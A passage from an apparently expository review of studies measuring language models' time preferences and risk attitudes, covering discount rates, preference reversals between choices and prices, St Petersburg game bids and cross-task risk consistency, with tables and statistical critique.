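The order of the options strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern. The corresponding figures were 96% and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 92% and 83% for GPT-5.4. Changing the framing, either who was deciding or what the prompt emphasised, shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

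Most of the prompts added a deadline and told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit by then. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month option pays out in time, so the right answer does not depend on how patient the model is. The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year option.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
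|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a reasoning stage. Its figures near 50% come from almost always choosing whichever option came first. At these three deadlines, it gave the same answer in both orders at most 6% of the time. Swapping the labels had little effect on most models at the six-month and ten-year deadlines, but a larger effect on several of them at the deadlines in between.

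Only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 respected the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. Most open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer did so less than half the time.

The Claude models choose the larger sum, which arrives after ten years, nearly 0% of the time when the deadline is under ten years and 99% of the time when it is ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue from this jump that the models follow a simple rule ("under ten years, take the short option") rather than reasoning about the deadline, but a model that reasoned correctly would make the same choices. Better evidence for a simple rule is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to option order at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, where the ten-year option is clearly better. Claude Opus 4.7 did not, and at 50 years it did better than GPT-5.4, which the paper rates as the closest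 to rational.

These failures also cast doubt on the apparent patience of the small models. A discount rate measures patience only if the chooser takes the delay into account. A model that picks a ten-year payout when it has a two-year deadline may just be picking the larger number.

### Interest rates implied by choices for a user

*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, takes more care to separate preferences from mistakes. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. The later amount rose in small steps, and each model answered every question 20 times, with the options in reverse order half the time. The researchers then estimated the annual interest rate that best matched the choices. For example, a chooser with a 5% rate should switch to the later payment at about $105 when the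 delay is one year.

Each rate comes with a reliability score, which measures how closely the model's choices follow a single clean switch from one option to the other, with 1 as a perfect match. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80 overall, and newer models tended to score higher. As a second check, the researchers told 15 models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply. All 15 chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their rates.

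| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

The rates are annual and continuously compounded, so a model that discounts exponentially would have the same rate in every column. GPT-5 comes close, but several other models have a much higher rate for a one-month delay, which *EconEvals* suggests could reflect a fixed cost of waiting. In one of its 20 answers to the question, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, reasoning that $5 was not worth the trouble and that the payment might never arrive.

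Although discount rates changed with the delay, the order of the models was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the one-month and five-year rates across all 16 models. In a test of 36 user names on six models, the names had no significant effect, and the choice of model accounted for 98% of the variation in rates. Changing the question format had a larger effect than changing the delay or adding a name.

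*EconEvals* agrees less well with the questionnaire, where Claude's k was 0.0016. A model with that k would want $129 in six months or $158 in a year in place of $100 now. The amounts in *EconEvals* stop at $115 and $120 for those delays, so such a model would have taken the $100 every time. Instead, the Claude models switched to the later payment at between $103 and $106 for a six-month delay. Over one year, their rates correspond to a k between 0.0001 and 0.0003, roughly six to thirteen times lower than on the questionnaire. The two studies may have used different versions of Claude, but the prompts also asked for different things. The questionnaire prompt described a 35-year-old choosing for themselves. *EconEvals* had the model choose for someone else, and most of the resulting rates are close to what savings and bonds have typically paid. A model giving financial advice might well compare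 the offer with a market interest rate, which is not the same as having a time preference.

### Whether one curve fits

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the shape of the discount curve. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found the multiple M at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. A payment after that delay keeps 1/M of its worth. For example, if a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in two years, M is 1.5, so a payment two years away keeps two thirds of its worth.

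A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discount curve closely, while an exponential fitted it poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend applies only to models whose answers did.

The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic discount curve doesn't imply this, because the weight also depends on the discount rate k. A chooser with k = 0.25 per day is just as hyperbolic as one with k = 0.0016, but values $1 due in a year at about one cent.

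The *EconEvals* figures for GPT-4o are also hard to fit with a hyperbola. Its one-month rate of 12.7% corresponds to k = 0.00035. A hyperbolic chooser with that k would have an annual rate of 12.0% over one year and 9.9% over five years, and the measured rates were 5.7% and 6.0%. An exponential chooser with a 6% rate who also wants 56 cents for the trouble of waiting comes much closer:

| | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
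|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, measured | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Hyperbola, k = 0.00035 | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| 6% a year plus 56 cents | 12.7% | 7.1% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

The two studies used different amounts and wording, so each result could be correct for the questions used in that study. If so, the shape of GPT-4o's discount curve also depends on the question format.

For some models, no discount curve fits at all. *Sparks of Rationality* modelled the probability of waiting as

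P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·r))),

where d is the delay and r is the premium, meaning the extra amount as a fraction of the earlier payment. If the earlier payment is immediate, a hyperbolic chooser is indifferent when r = kd. On a plot of premium against delay, the points of indifference should therefore form a rising line with slope k = −b_d/b_p. For Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning stage switched on, the line sloped downwards. The longer the delay, the less compensation the model needed, which would mean a negative k. Qwen3-8B's line rose as expected, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

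### Why models look more patient than people in some studies and less in others

The earliest studies found that models were impatient. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward almost regardless of the amounts. GPT-4 responded to the amounts, but its discount rates were considerably higher than people's. Both models were more patient when the questions were in German or Mandarin, languages that often describe the future in the present tense. In *LLM Economicus?*, Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo (2024) tested a wider range of models and found that most did not behave consistently across economic settings.

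Later results point both ways. The table converts them to the same units.

| Respondent and format | Value today of $1 due in a year | Amount in 30 days as good as $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, choosing for a user | $0.95 | $100.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, choosing for a user | $0.89 | $102.09 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | $0.63 | $104.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | $0.52 | $107.50 |
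| People, questionnaire | $0.17 | $139 |
| Qwen3-4B, search (median) | $0.13 | $154 |

The one-year values for the questionnaire and the search are extrapolations, since the longest delay in either was 186 days.

Newer models are not always more patient. In *EconEvals*, the overall discount rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Differences between generations also cannot explain why a single model, Qwen3-4B, has estimates both above and below the human figure.

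Part of the explanation is that each test can measure only the rates its questions cover. A person with k = 0.013 would want $139 in a month to give up $100 now, but the most available in *EconEvals* for that delay is $105. This person would take the $100 every time, giving the same answers as someone far less patient. The questionnaire, in contrast, cannot measure very low rates. Its most demanding item, $54 now or $55 in 117 days, is worth waiting for at any annual rate below 5.7%. Half of the models in *EconEvals* have an overall rate below this, so if their rates carried over, they would wait on all 27 items.

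How researchers summarise the answers also matters. In the questionnaire's scoring, an answer far out of line counts as a single error. In the search, the same answer can shift the mean substantially, or be excluded from both the mean and the median if the model refuses the maximum.

A model that estimates how people choose could also appear as patient as a person. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, the model's output described its choices as estimates of this kind. It chose 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but chose to wait when the earlier payment was 16 cents. These choices imply a discount rate k between 0.009 and 0.013, which is close to the human figure, but they come from only one exchange.

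The human rate of 0.013 comes from the questionnaire, so comparing it with Qwen3-4B's search median mixes two formats. If people's rates also rose in a search, Qwen3-4B could still be more patient than people.

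## Risk attitudes in choices, prices and direct questions

A preregistered 2026 experiment tested for preference reversals in four models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models often chose the safer bet in a pair but priced the riskier one higher, as did most of the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 study.

### Choices and selling prices

The experiment used 28 pairs of bets, each with a likelier, smaller win (the P bet) and a less likely, larger win (the $ bet). In some pairs the bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others one bet was modestly better. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was plainly better, served as a check.

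For each pair, the experimenter asked three questions in separate sessions: which bet the model preferred, its selling price for the P bet, and its selling price for the $ bet. Each model answered every question ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest, in each of three wordings. One wording gave the odds as decimals and another as fractions. The third described the choice in terms of bets the model already owned, which makes it comparable to a sale. The total was 4 × 2 × 3 × 36 × 3 × 10 = 25,920 calls.

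Let c be the share of choices that go to the P bet, and v the chance that the model prices the P bet higher, with ties counted as half. If choices and prices from separate sessions are paired at random, the chance that they conflict is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers the classic reversal (choosing P but pricing $ higher), and the second covers the opposite one. Given these two shares, the conflict is at least |c − v|.

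Suppose a model chooses the P bet in 8 of 10 samples, so c = 0.8. It prices the $ bet higher 60% of the time, the P bet higher 30% of the time, and the two equally 10% of the time, so v = 0.35, counting each tie as half. The inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Pairing choices with prices so that they agree as often as possible would only reduce it to 0.45.

A model that is indifferent between the bets and answers at random has c = v = 0.5 and an inconsistency of 0.5, so the measure needs careful interpretation. For such a model, the forced minimum is zero and conflicts split evenly between the two directions. The table gives the averages for the decimal wording.

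| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose P, priced $ higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose $, priced P higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Forced minimum | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The 48.4% figure is about what random answers would produce, so alone it is not evidence of a reversal. The direction of the reversals is better evidence that the models were not just answering at random, since classic reversals outnumber opposite ones by at least four to one at both settings. The forced minimum is also evidence of this, but sampling error inflates it because |c − v| can never be negative. With ten answers per question, a model answering at random would show a minimum of roughly 16%.

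Subtracting the opposite reversals from the classic ones avoids this problem, because the difference equals c − v, and random errors in it cancel out over many pairs. At the lowest setting, the models chose the P bet 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher; at the highest, the gap was 20 points. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with attractive bets, the gap ranged from 14 to 39 points.

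These figures do not establish that each model fails the condition that O'Donoghue and colleagues set for a single chooser, which is that c and v lie on the same side of one half. The inconsistency can be rewritten as

½ − ½(2c − 1)(2v − 1),

which exceeds 0.5 exactly when c and v lie on opposite sides. The worked example fails the condition, but an average of 30.7% could arise in two ways. A model might always choose the P bet and price it higher 70% of the time, which meets the condition on every pair. Or it might reverse completely on three pairs in ten and be perfectly consistent on the rest. At the lowest setting, an average so close to 50% could meet the condition everywhere only if choices or prices were near a toss-up on almost every pair.

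More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from answers becoming more repeatable. The part of the inconsistency above the forced minimum, which exists only when choices and prices both vary between samples, fell from 14.2 points to 3.6, while the minimum fell by 7.1 points. It isn't clear why the higher reasoning setting helped, because providers use it to control several things at once. Models wrote about ten times as much visible text at that setting on average, but Gemini wrote slightly less and still became more consistent.

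Refusals and display order are unlikely to explain the reversals. No model refused outright, only nine answers were unreadable, and each bet appeared first equally often. Inconsistency was low on the eight check pairs, so the models could compare bets when they did not have to trade probability against payoff.

Tak and colleagues, cited in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), found that language models widely violate the axioms of expected utility, and that models using additional reasoning tokens comply with them substantially better.

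### Five measures on fifty models

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, reach a more favourable conclusion about consistency. They tested 50 models and report that each has a stable "risk persona". They used five measures and asked each question 100 times:

- a direct question about whether the model is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving
- a rating of its willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10
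- the Gneezy–Potters task, in which the model decides how much of $10 to stake on an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much
- the Eckel–Grossman task, in which it picks one of six options that each pay a low or a high amount with equal probability, from a certain $28 (option A) to $2 or $70 (option F)
- a division of $100 between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds, given as a score from 0 to 10.

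In the Gneezy–Potters task, some models staked everything every time and others staked little or nothing. A risk-neutral chooser would stake everything, because each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average.

To test whether the ranking of the models was stable, Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the amounts by 10 and by 100 and compared the new rankings with the original. The table shows the share of variation in the new ranks that the original ranks explained.

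| Task | Amounts × 10 | Amounts × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Index fund or bonds | 73% | 95% |
| Eckel–Grossman | 64% | 45% |
| Gneezy–Potters | 46% | 51% |

The lowest figure, 45%, is equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.67, which is high by the standards of human risk measures. But only the dollar amounts changed in these comparisons, so a model that tends to answer "5" to a particular prompt would keep its rank even if that tendency had nothing to do with risk.

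The paper also compares formats by testing whether a model's answers to the direct question predict its other answers. They do, in the expected direction. A model that always calls itself risk-loving rates its willingness to take risks about 3.6 points higher than one that always calls itself risk-neutral. Self-described risk-lovers also differ significantly from self-described risk-avoiders in each of the three investment tasks. A significant difference between groups does not show that the models keep the same order across formats, or that one risk parameter fits both formats.

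The published averages make it possible to check the parameter for one model, Mistral-7B. Ouyang and colleagues tested the model before and after training it further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The last two columns convert the averages into γ, the parameter of constant relative risk aversion, counting only the money in the task.

| Measure | Before | After | γ before | γ after |
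|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 | – | – |
| Index fund share (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 | – | – |
| Gneezy–Potters stake (of $10) | $5.65 | $1.05 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Eckel–Grossman option (A = 1, F = 6) | 4.05 | 2 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 1.16 to 3.46 |

The two tasks imply different levels of risk aversion. Before the training, Mistral's average choice in the Eckel–Grossman task was close to option D. A chooser whose γ fits option D would stake about $1 in the Gneezy–Potters task, but Mistral staked $5.65.

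The model became more cautious on all four measures after the training, which may have changed a shared attitude to risk. However, the cautious answer in all four is also a low number or an early letter, so a general shift towards such answers could produce the same results. The direct question provides some evidence against this, because its options appeared in random order and the retrained model still always called itself risk-averse. The change was also hard to undo by prompting. When told to be risk-loving, the original model staked $8.16 in the Gneezy–Potters task, while the retrained model staked nothing. Across five models that received this kind of training, a 10% increase in ethics scores was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking.

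### Reading token scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster measured risk attitudes without asking for a number. They treat the score that a model gives to the token "A" or "B" as the utility of the portfolio with that label. If the model values portfolios by V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ², the gap between the two scores should be

u_A − u_B = κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − β(R_A − R_B)].

Here κ is how sensitive the scores are to a difference in value. For open models, regressing the score gaps on the differences in μ and R gives κ and β. For closed models, both parameters are estimated from repeated choices.

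A positive β means little if the choices follow no consistent preference, so the paper first applies six checks:

- **Completeness:** the model puts all its probability on the labels offered.
- **Reflexivity:** two identical portfolios under different labels are equally likely to be chosen.
- **Monotonicity:** a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk beats the alternative.
- **Transitivity:** a model that prefers A to B and B to C in separate prompts also prefers A to C.
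- **Continuity:** as a portfolio improves gradually from worse than a reference to better, the model passes through indifference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** adding a third portfolio that is worse than both originals leaves the odds between those two unchanged.

All twelve models had perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity. Transitivity was at least 0.96 for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.86). Most models failed reflexivity almost completely because they strongly favoured one label when the two portfolios were identical. This does not harm the user, who gets the same portfolio either way.

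The last check produced the more serious failure. Its score is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios. A higher score is meant to indicate greater stability, but D also grows with κ, so the check penalises models that express strong preferences. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing D by κ converts the shift into percentage points of expected return, though only approximately, because each score is an average over many comparisons.

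| Model | κ | Score | Odds change by a factor of | Equivalent change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.122 | 15 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.322 | 5.2 | 2.6 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.644 | 2.1 | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.327 | 5.1 | 6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.763 | 1.6 | 3.0 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.824 | 1.4 | 3.6 points |
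| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.920 | 1.2 | 4.2 points |

By this measure, the irrelevant option affects Gemma 4 the least and Llama 3.1 8B among the most. Although Llama's odds barely moved, this is because its scores hardly change with anything in the portfolios.

Because κ differs between models, how often a model picks the safer option is also an unreliable measure of its caution. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows in theory that when choices are noisy, a more risk-averse chooser can pick the safer option less often than a less risk-averse one. In the portfolio estimates, for example, Llama 3.1 8B has a β nearly three times that of Qwen 3 14B (0.0091 against 0.0033). Both models favour a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation over one with an 8% return and a 40% standard deviation. With label effects removed, the formula predicts that Qwen will choose the safer portfolio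 79% of the time and Llama only 61%.

When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected pairs of portfolios with random ones, no open model's β changed by more than about 12%, and only the two Qwen models, which were nearly tied, swapped places. Changes of wording had a much larger effect. The compact wording had already moved Llama 3.1 8B from second most risk-averse of the seven models to least. A third version, which replaced "choose" with "select" and "options" with "portfolios", made it the most risk-averse. The rank correlation between this version and the compact one is −0.04.

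Asking four of the models to reason before choosing also changed their ranking by risk aversion. Gemma 2 went from third most risk-averse to first. Its β rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097, while the β values of Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B fell by more than 40%. All four κ values rose, so choices became more decisive. Similarly, in the experiment on prices, answers became more repeatable with more reasoning.

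Training can set the parameter directly. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On new portfolios they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals. This is inconsistent with their own standard errors, but the misses are small in absolute terms. The trained models also treated identical portfolios almost equally, with reflexivity scores of about 0.99, so a model of this kind need not be sensitive to labels.

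### How models keep their order while contradicting themselves

The two sets of results are compatible, because models can keep the same ranking across formats even when each model is inconsistent between them. Consider three hypothetical models that choose the P bet 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and price it higher 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. Their order from most to least cautious is the same in both formats. But each has a forced inconsistency of 30%, and the second prefers the P bet when choosing and the $ bet when pricing. Any bias that affects all models about equally will preserve their ranking while making each one inconsistent.

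The stability of the ranking also depends on which models are compared. If some models stake everything and others stake nothing, shifts of a dollar or two hardly change the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues had a sample like this, with 50 models that included many small open ones. The β values in the portfolio study differ by a factor of less than four, so a change of wording can reorder the models more easily. Some comparisons are still dependable. Gemma 4's value stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings, and the model was more risk-averse than Qwen 3 14B in each. Llama 3.1 8B's value ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091, so its position relative to most of the others depends on the prompt.

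The ranking of models stayed fairly stable when studies kept the same prompt and used larger amounts or new portfolios, but it did not hold when the prompt itself changed. A stable ranking within one prompt may therefore partly reflect how each model responds to that prompt.

### Bids in the St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet people typically offer only a small sum to play.

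Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At temperature 0, 25 models gave a finite bid, with a median of $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 models did, with a median of $10. These bids look like the caution people ordinarily show.

The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if no toss lands heads. The cap makes the expected value exactly $21, with $1 coming from each of the 20 tosses and $1 from the final prize. At each temperature, at least 25 of the 28 models bid exactly $21.

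The capped game never pays more than the original, so it is inconsistent to bid more for it. The two pay the same unless the first 20 tosses all land tails, which happens about once in a million games, and then the original pays at least twice as much. But at least half of the models bid $20 or less for the original at temperature 0, so at least 11 of them must have bid more for the capped game.

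No single value of the risk-aversion parameter γ can produce these bids. If utility depends only on the prize money, a chooser with constant relative risk aversion who values the original game at $10 has γ ≈ 0.22 and would pay about $9.50 for the capped version. A bid of $21 for the capped game implies γ = 0, and a chooser with γ = 0 would pay any amount for the original.

Other variations also produced odd bids. When the researchers gave the models $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, about half bid $100 per play, the most they could afford, which would lose money more than 95% of the time. In another variation, which gave the models either $100 or $10,000, 13 models bid close to all their money or gave another extreme answer, and 10 changed their bids little or not at all between the two amounts. When the researchers described the player as a farm-produce grader, a nurse or an IT manager,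 only four to six models raised their bids steadily with income.

Asking the models to imagine being human made their responses only a little more human-like. At temperature 0, it raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 and left 65% unchanged. Huang and colleagues decided which patterns were human-like based on earlier research with people, rather than a new human experiment with the same prompts, so the counts depend on their classification. The comparison between the original and capped games does not have this weakness because it does not depend on a human benchmark.

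The choice of models probably contributed to the result. The study excluded models that could not work out the game's expected value, so the remaining models were more likely to calculate the $21. It also switched off reasoning in most models, and those models might bid differently with reasoning on.

### Attribute focus, recognition and noise

Random error could explain much of the gap between choices and prices, if prices are noisier than choices. A model that prefers the P bet, chooses it 80% of the time and prices it above the other bet only 51% of the time would show 39% classic reversals and 10% opposite ones. Those rates are close to the averages at the lowest reasoning setting, so the averages do not rule out a stable preference. However, random error would not lead most models to the same $21. O'Donoghue and colleagues also describe recent theories in which a person has stable preferences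 but perceives values imprecisely, and this imprecision biases the answers differently in each procedure. A model that fit such a theory would give the same answers as a model with one preference for choosing and another for pricing, and the experiments so far cannot distinguish between them.

A second explanation is attribute focus, or scale compatibility, in which stating a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar prize. This can be tested by changing the units of the answer, as *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) did with people. Participants valued risky options higher than safer ones when they stated an equivalent amount of money, and lower when they stated an equivalent probability. Similarly, people favoured the payment with the longer delay when they answered in money and the one with the shorter delay when they answered in time. The experiment on models elicited only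 selling prices, so it did not test this explanation. The units of the answer also cannot explain the St Petersburg result, because bids were in dollars in both games.

Recognition fits better there. The original game is famous, and a model may have learned from its training text that people offer small sums. The capped version is less familiar, so the model may calculate instead. Alternatively, the models may not recognise the game at all, and may bid the expected value when it is a payable amount and a modest round number when it is infinite. Either explanation would account for the bids Huang and colleagues recorded when they had models state the expected value first. Of the 28 models, 23 still made a finite bid for the original game, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on temperature.

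The same habit could produce some of the reversals between choices and prices. A model that calculates expected value when pricing, but favours the likelier win when choosing, would reverse whenever the $ bet has the higher expected value. When the expected values are close, it would price the two bets almost equally, and when the P bet has the higher expected value, its prices would match its choices. If attribute focus were the cause, the model would often overprice the $ bet even when the expected values are equal. Comparing the three kinds of pair in the 2026 experiment could help to separate the explanations.

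Unfamiliar questions would help test for recognition. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The researchers tell a model that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, then ask whether it prefers a sure amount of one currency or a lottery that pays 10 units of either. Because the currencies have equal value, a preference for the one people supposedly like would suggest imitation. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the classic pairs and uses gambles on $100, $50 or nothing with varying probabilities. Its prompts ask for a maximum price in one format and a choice in the other.

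## Risk attitudes across finance, medicine, navigation and everyday risks

The ranking of models from most to least cautious mostly held when only the dollar amounts changed, but nearly all of those tests were about money. A hospital would want to know whether a model that invests cautiously is also cautious with patients. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone, triaging patients and investing. They conclude that most of the models have a risk attitude that carries over from one task to another.

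### Separating perceived danger from the decision

A model can act cautiously because it rates the danger as high, or because it chooses safe options at any level of danger. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues recorded a danger rating from 0 to 100 in every trial and sorted each decision into a category from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive).

| Task | Danger rating | Decision | What counts as cautious |
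|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Danger of the environment, rated after the flight | Moves on a grid with walls and a hidden wind | More moves up or down, fewer towards the goal |
| Triage | Patient's risk, rated at the time of the decision | One of five urgency levels | A more urgent level |
| Investment | Market risk, rated alongside the decision | Split between three assets | Less money in the most volatile asset |

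For each model in each task, they fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how likely each category is at a given danger rating:

log odds of (category k or lower) = θ_k − βx, for k = 1 to 4.

Here x is the danger rating divided by 100. The slope β, called the sensitivity score, measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. It was negative throughout, so higher ratings went with more cautious decisions. If β is −10, for example, a 10-point rise in the danger rating multiplies the odds of a decision in category k or lower by about 2.7.

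The fitted probabilities also give an average decision at each rating. The bias score is the area under the curve of average decision against rating, from x = 0 to x = 1, and can range from 1 (cautious) to 5 (aggressive). A model that always chose category 2 would have a bias score of 2 and a sensitivity of zero. If the average decision fell in a straight line from 5 at no danger to 1 at maximum danger, the bias score would be 3.

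### Five models that kept their order and one that did not

The following table ranks the models by bias score, with 1 as the most cautious. The scores come from 100 trials per task with varied conditions. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which each model was given three fixed conditions per task, 30 times each. They show how much the danger rating varied under identical conditions (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) and how often the model made its most common decision at similar ratings.

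| Model | Drone | Triage | Investment | Variation in rating | Most common decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 16.1% | 80.3% |

All six models ranked in the same order of caution in the triage and investment tasks. In the drone task, five of them kept that order, but Grok 4 went from most cautious to most aggressive.

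Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings by comparing every pair of models. Six models make 15 pairs. Moving Grok 4 from one end to the other reverses its five pairs and leaves the other ten unchanged, so

τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33.

With so few models, a τ of 0.33 is not evidence of a relationship (p = 0.469). The τ between triage and investment is 1.00 (p = 0.003).

Sun and colleagues also report Kendall's W, which measures the agreement among all three rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. W is 1.00 without Grok 4 (p = 0.017) and 0.62 with it (p ≈ 0.10).

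Dropping the one model that disagrees, after seeing the results, overstates the agreement. But chance is still an unlikely explanation for the order of the other five. The test behind these p-values is a rough approximation for so few models, so a direct count is more informative. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so three random rankings of them would all match once in 14,400 times. Even if the researchers could drop any one of the six models, random rankings would give a perfect match at most once in 2,400 times.

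The study cannot show how common exceptions like Grok 4 are. Even if the six models were a random sample, finding five stable ones would be compatible with a true share of stable models anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. One exception can also matter a great deal in practice. Someone who used the investment task to choose a cautious drone pilot would have picked Grok 4, the most aggressive pilot of the six.

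The order of the sensitivity scores changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that sensitivity depends partly on the task, for example on how widely the danger ratings vary and what the decision categories mean. The order may also have changed because β is hard to estimate when a model almost always makes the same decision at a given rating, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In that case, increasingly steep curves can fit the data about equally well.

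### What the bias score may be measuring

The bias score depends on both a model's choices and how it uses the rating scale. Suppose two models always choose the same portfolios, but one rates the same market's risk at 40 and the other at 70. The model that answers 70 appears to accept more risk, although the danger is the same, so it gets a more aggressive score. If it gives high ratings in every task, it will look aggressive in all of them.

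Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that models tend to answer towards one end of a scale whatever the question, and that the direction and size of this tendency are fairly stable within a model. A stable order of bias scores could therefore partly reflect these rating habits.

In the drone task, the wind pushes the drone along the same axis as the goal, so moving up or down does not correct for the wind and may only take the drone around a wall. The model also rates the danger after the flight, when it has seen the number of collisions, so the rating cannot be the belief that guided its moves. Grok 4's reversal may therefore reflect its choice of route more than its attitude to risk.

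A stable order also does not mean that a model has the same risk parameter in each task. The decision categories are urgency levels in triage but clusters that the researchers derived from the pooled decisions in the other two tasks, so a bias score of 2.5 in both triage and investment would not imply the same willingness to take risks. None of the scores converts into a γ, so a model's triage results cannot predict which portfolio it will choose.

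The comparison with people is also limited. Sun and colleagues found that the models' attitudes fell within a narrow part of the human range and attributed this to alignment training. But on average, six draws from a normal distribution span only about half the range of 100 draws (2.5 standard deviations against 5.0), so some narrowing would appear even if models varied as much as people. The paper does not report whether the 100 people ranked in the same order from task to task. In the Basel and Berlin study, the mean correlation between risk-taking tasks was only 0.08.

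### Scenarios with stated odds

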